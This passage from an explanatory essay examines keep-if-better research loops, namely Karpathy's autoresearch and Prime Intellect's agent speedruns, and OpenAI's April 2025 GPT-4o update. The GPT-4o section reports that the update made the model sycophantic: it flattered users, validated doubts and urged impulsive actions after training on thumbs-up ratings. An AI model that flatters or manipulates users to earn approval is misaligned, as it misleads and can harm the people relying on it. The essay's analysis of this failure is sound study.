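Part of a real gain may still depend on the five-minute limit. According to adlrocha, the biggest single gain in the 126-experiment session came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, but larger models that train for hours can need larger batches. A guide on Mintlify reports that in Karpathy's nanochat project, on which autoresearch is based, a run with twice the batch size trained a larger model in 5% less time. Repeating the five-minute test with new seeds would confirm the benefit of small batches but wouldn't show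 whether it holds in longer runs.

### The test on a larger model

Karpathy tested for this with changes from a separate run. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11% faster.

The benchmark behind this figure is the time a nanochat model needs, on a machine with eight H100 processors, to outperform GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on CORE, an average of 22 evaluations. The leaderboard record was 2.02 hours on March 4, 2026, after a change of dataset had reduced it from 2.76. The agent's 20 changes cut it to 1.80 hours, and Karpathy later reported that a second round of autoresearch had cut it to 1.65.

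This is better evidence than another five-minute run would be. The larger model has twice as many layers, trains for much longer and has to pass a different test, so a lucky seed on the small model would give it no advantage. A gain that existed only under the five-minute limit would also tend to disappear at the larger scale.

However, the result covers the 20 changes only as a group, so some could be useless or slightly harmful if the others more than made up for them. The CORE score is also noisy, as the Mintlify guide warns, and the 2.02-hour model scored 0.2571, just above the required 0.2565. A lucky score could let someone stop training a little too early and claim a faster time. Luck is unlikely to explain a saving of 13 minutes, but it could matter for records set by smaller margins.

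METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, lists the nanochat speedups among "anecdotes about autonomous contributions". That label seems fair, because Karpathy ran the loop and chose what to report, and people are more likely to hear about such loops when they succeed. The case therefore can't show how often these loops make real progress, but it does show that a loop can accept pure noise and still improve the program.

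Other researchers have since adopted the loop. *Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (2026) uses it to improve a program that finds solar panels in aerial images, and keeps an edit if the score on 256 validation images rises at all. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to recordings of Quran recitation and adds held-out data to test which agents' improvements generalize.

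### Removing changes that no longer help

A team can also test its accepted changes by removing them one at a time. The AI company Prime Intellect did this in an experiment with two coding agents, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The agents made about 10,000 training runs, trying to reach a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. They tended to add components and rarely tried removing any.

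In one especially thorough round of removals, an agent improved its record by about 20 steps. That was a substantial gain, since the final record of 2,930 steps beat the human record by only 60. Prime Intellect attributes the gain to removing components that "were actually hurting", but the agent also retuned some settings in the same round, which may have contributed.

A component that is harmful now may have helped when the agent accepted it. In Prime Intellect's later experiment, which had 153 runs across 18 models, Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record. They had become useless after it added a new form of normalization. Removing a change can therefore show that it no longer helps, but not whether it ever did.

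The later experiment also had a much stricter test than autoresearch. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times on seeds it couldn't change. The target loss was 3.28, but the average had to be below 3.27859, so a program whose true average was exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. The starting program needed 3,290 steps to pass this test, while the public leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250.

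Noise also caused mistaken rejections. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after a bad result on one seed. Stronger models tried borderline ideas on three seeds, and used eight runs only when their estimate of the noise suggested the extra runs were worthwhile. They also went back to rejected ideas after the program changed.

Some agents reduced the noise more efficiently by comparing programs on a shared seed. Results still vary slightly when the same program runs twice on the same seed, but much less than they vary between seeds, so small differences between programs are easier to see. Agents that measured the noise themselves were concentrated near the top of the results, though this may be because more capable models are better at both measuring noise and finding improvements.

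### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The second case involves an error that retesting would not have removed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

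OpenAI developed its updates by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them into one model. This update included changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

The change to user feedback added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them.

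OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal pushes against flattery with a strength of 5 and each of three changes pushes toward it with a strength of 2. The primary signal outweighs any one or two of the changes, which total at most 4, but not all three, which total 6.

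This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

| Check on the combined model | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Users seemed to like the model | The metrics didn't capture sycophancy in enough detail |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user data |

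The A/B tests had a further weakness. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If flattery raised the ratings during training, it would probably raise them in the test too. This error was a bias rather than random noise, so testing more users would have measured the same misleading preference more precisely.

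A longer test might have helped. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's immediate reaction, and a user who enjoys praise for a bad business plan may regret it months later.

### The rollback and the new launch rules

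OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its approval process so that problems with behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is people's impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let some volunteers try certain updates before release.

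These measures address the failure better than a stricter significance threshold would, because they add evaluators that make different errors. The volunteers may be the weakest addition if they mostly give quick reactions, since they could like flattery as much as other users do. Their comments would be more useful if the volunteers used the model for some time and then described what they disliked.

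### How far the GPT-4o case supports the theory

The case fits the theory of inherited bias in that the changes had favorable test results and the product still got worse. It is weaker evidence about chains of keep-if-better decisions, because OpenAI tested the changes separately and released them in one update. The release was therefore a single acceptance of a combined candidate, with no series of incumbents.

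The direct training on a reward matters even more. A keep-if-better rule can only choose among proposed candidates. Reinforcement learning changes the model to earn higher ratings, so it can produce flattery even if no earlier proposal contained any. The new reward signal might therefore have caused the problem without any mistaken choice between versions, in which case the approval process failed only by letting the result through.

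OpenAI's explanation also comes from the company that made the mistake. Its description of the decision is fairly credible because it is unflattering. The company admits that it released the model despite a warning from its testers. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and writes that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, OpenAI put most of the blame on short-term feedback, but in a longer account a few days later it blamed several changes. It also wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

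Going back to the old version can show that the update as a whole was responsible, but not which part of it. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update that each left out one change and compare how much they flattered users, much as Prime Intellect's agents removed components one at a time. The published account describes no such comparison and gives no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update.

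The warning from the expert testers is also hard to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI would have avoided this release if it had followed the warning. But testers may feel that a good update is slightly off too, especially when its tone is unfamiliar. If they object to half of all good updates, always following their objections would block those improvements. To judge the new policy, OpenAI would need to know how often its testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out well.
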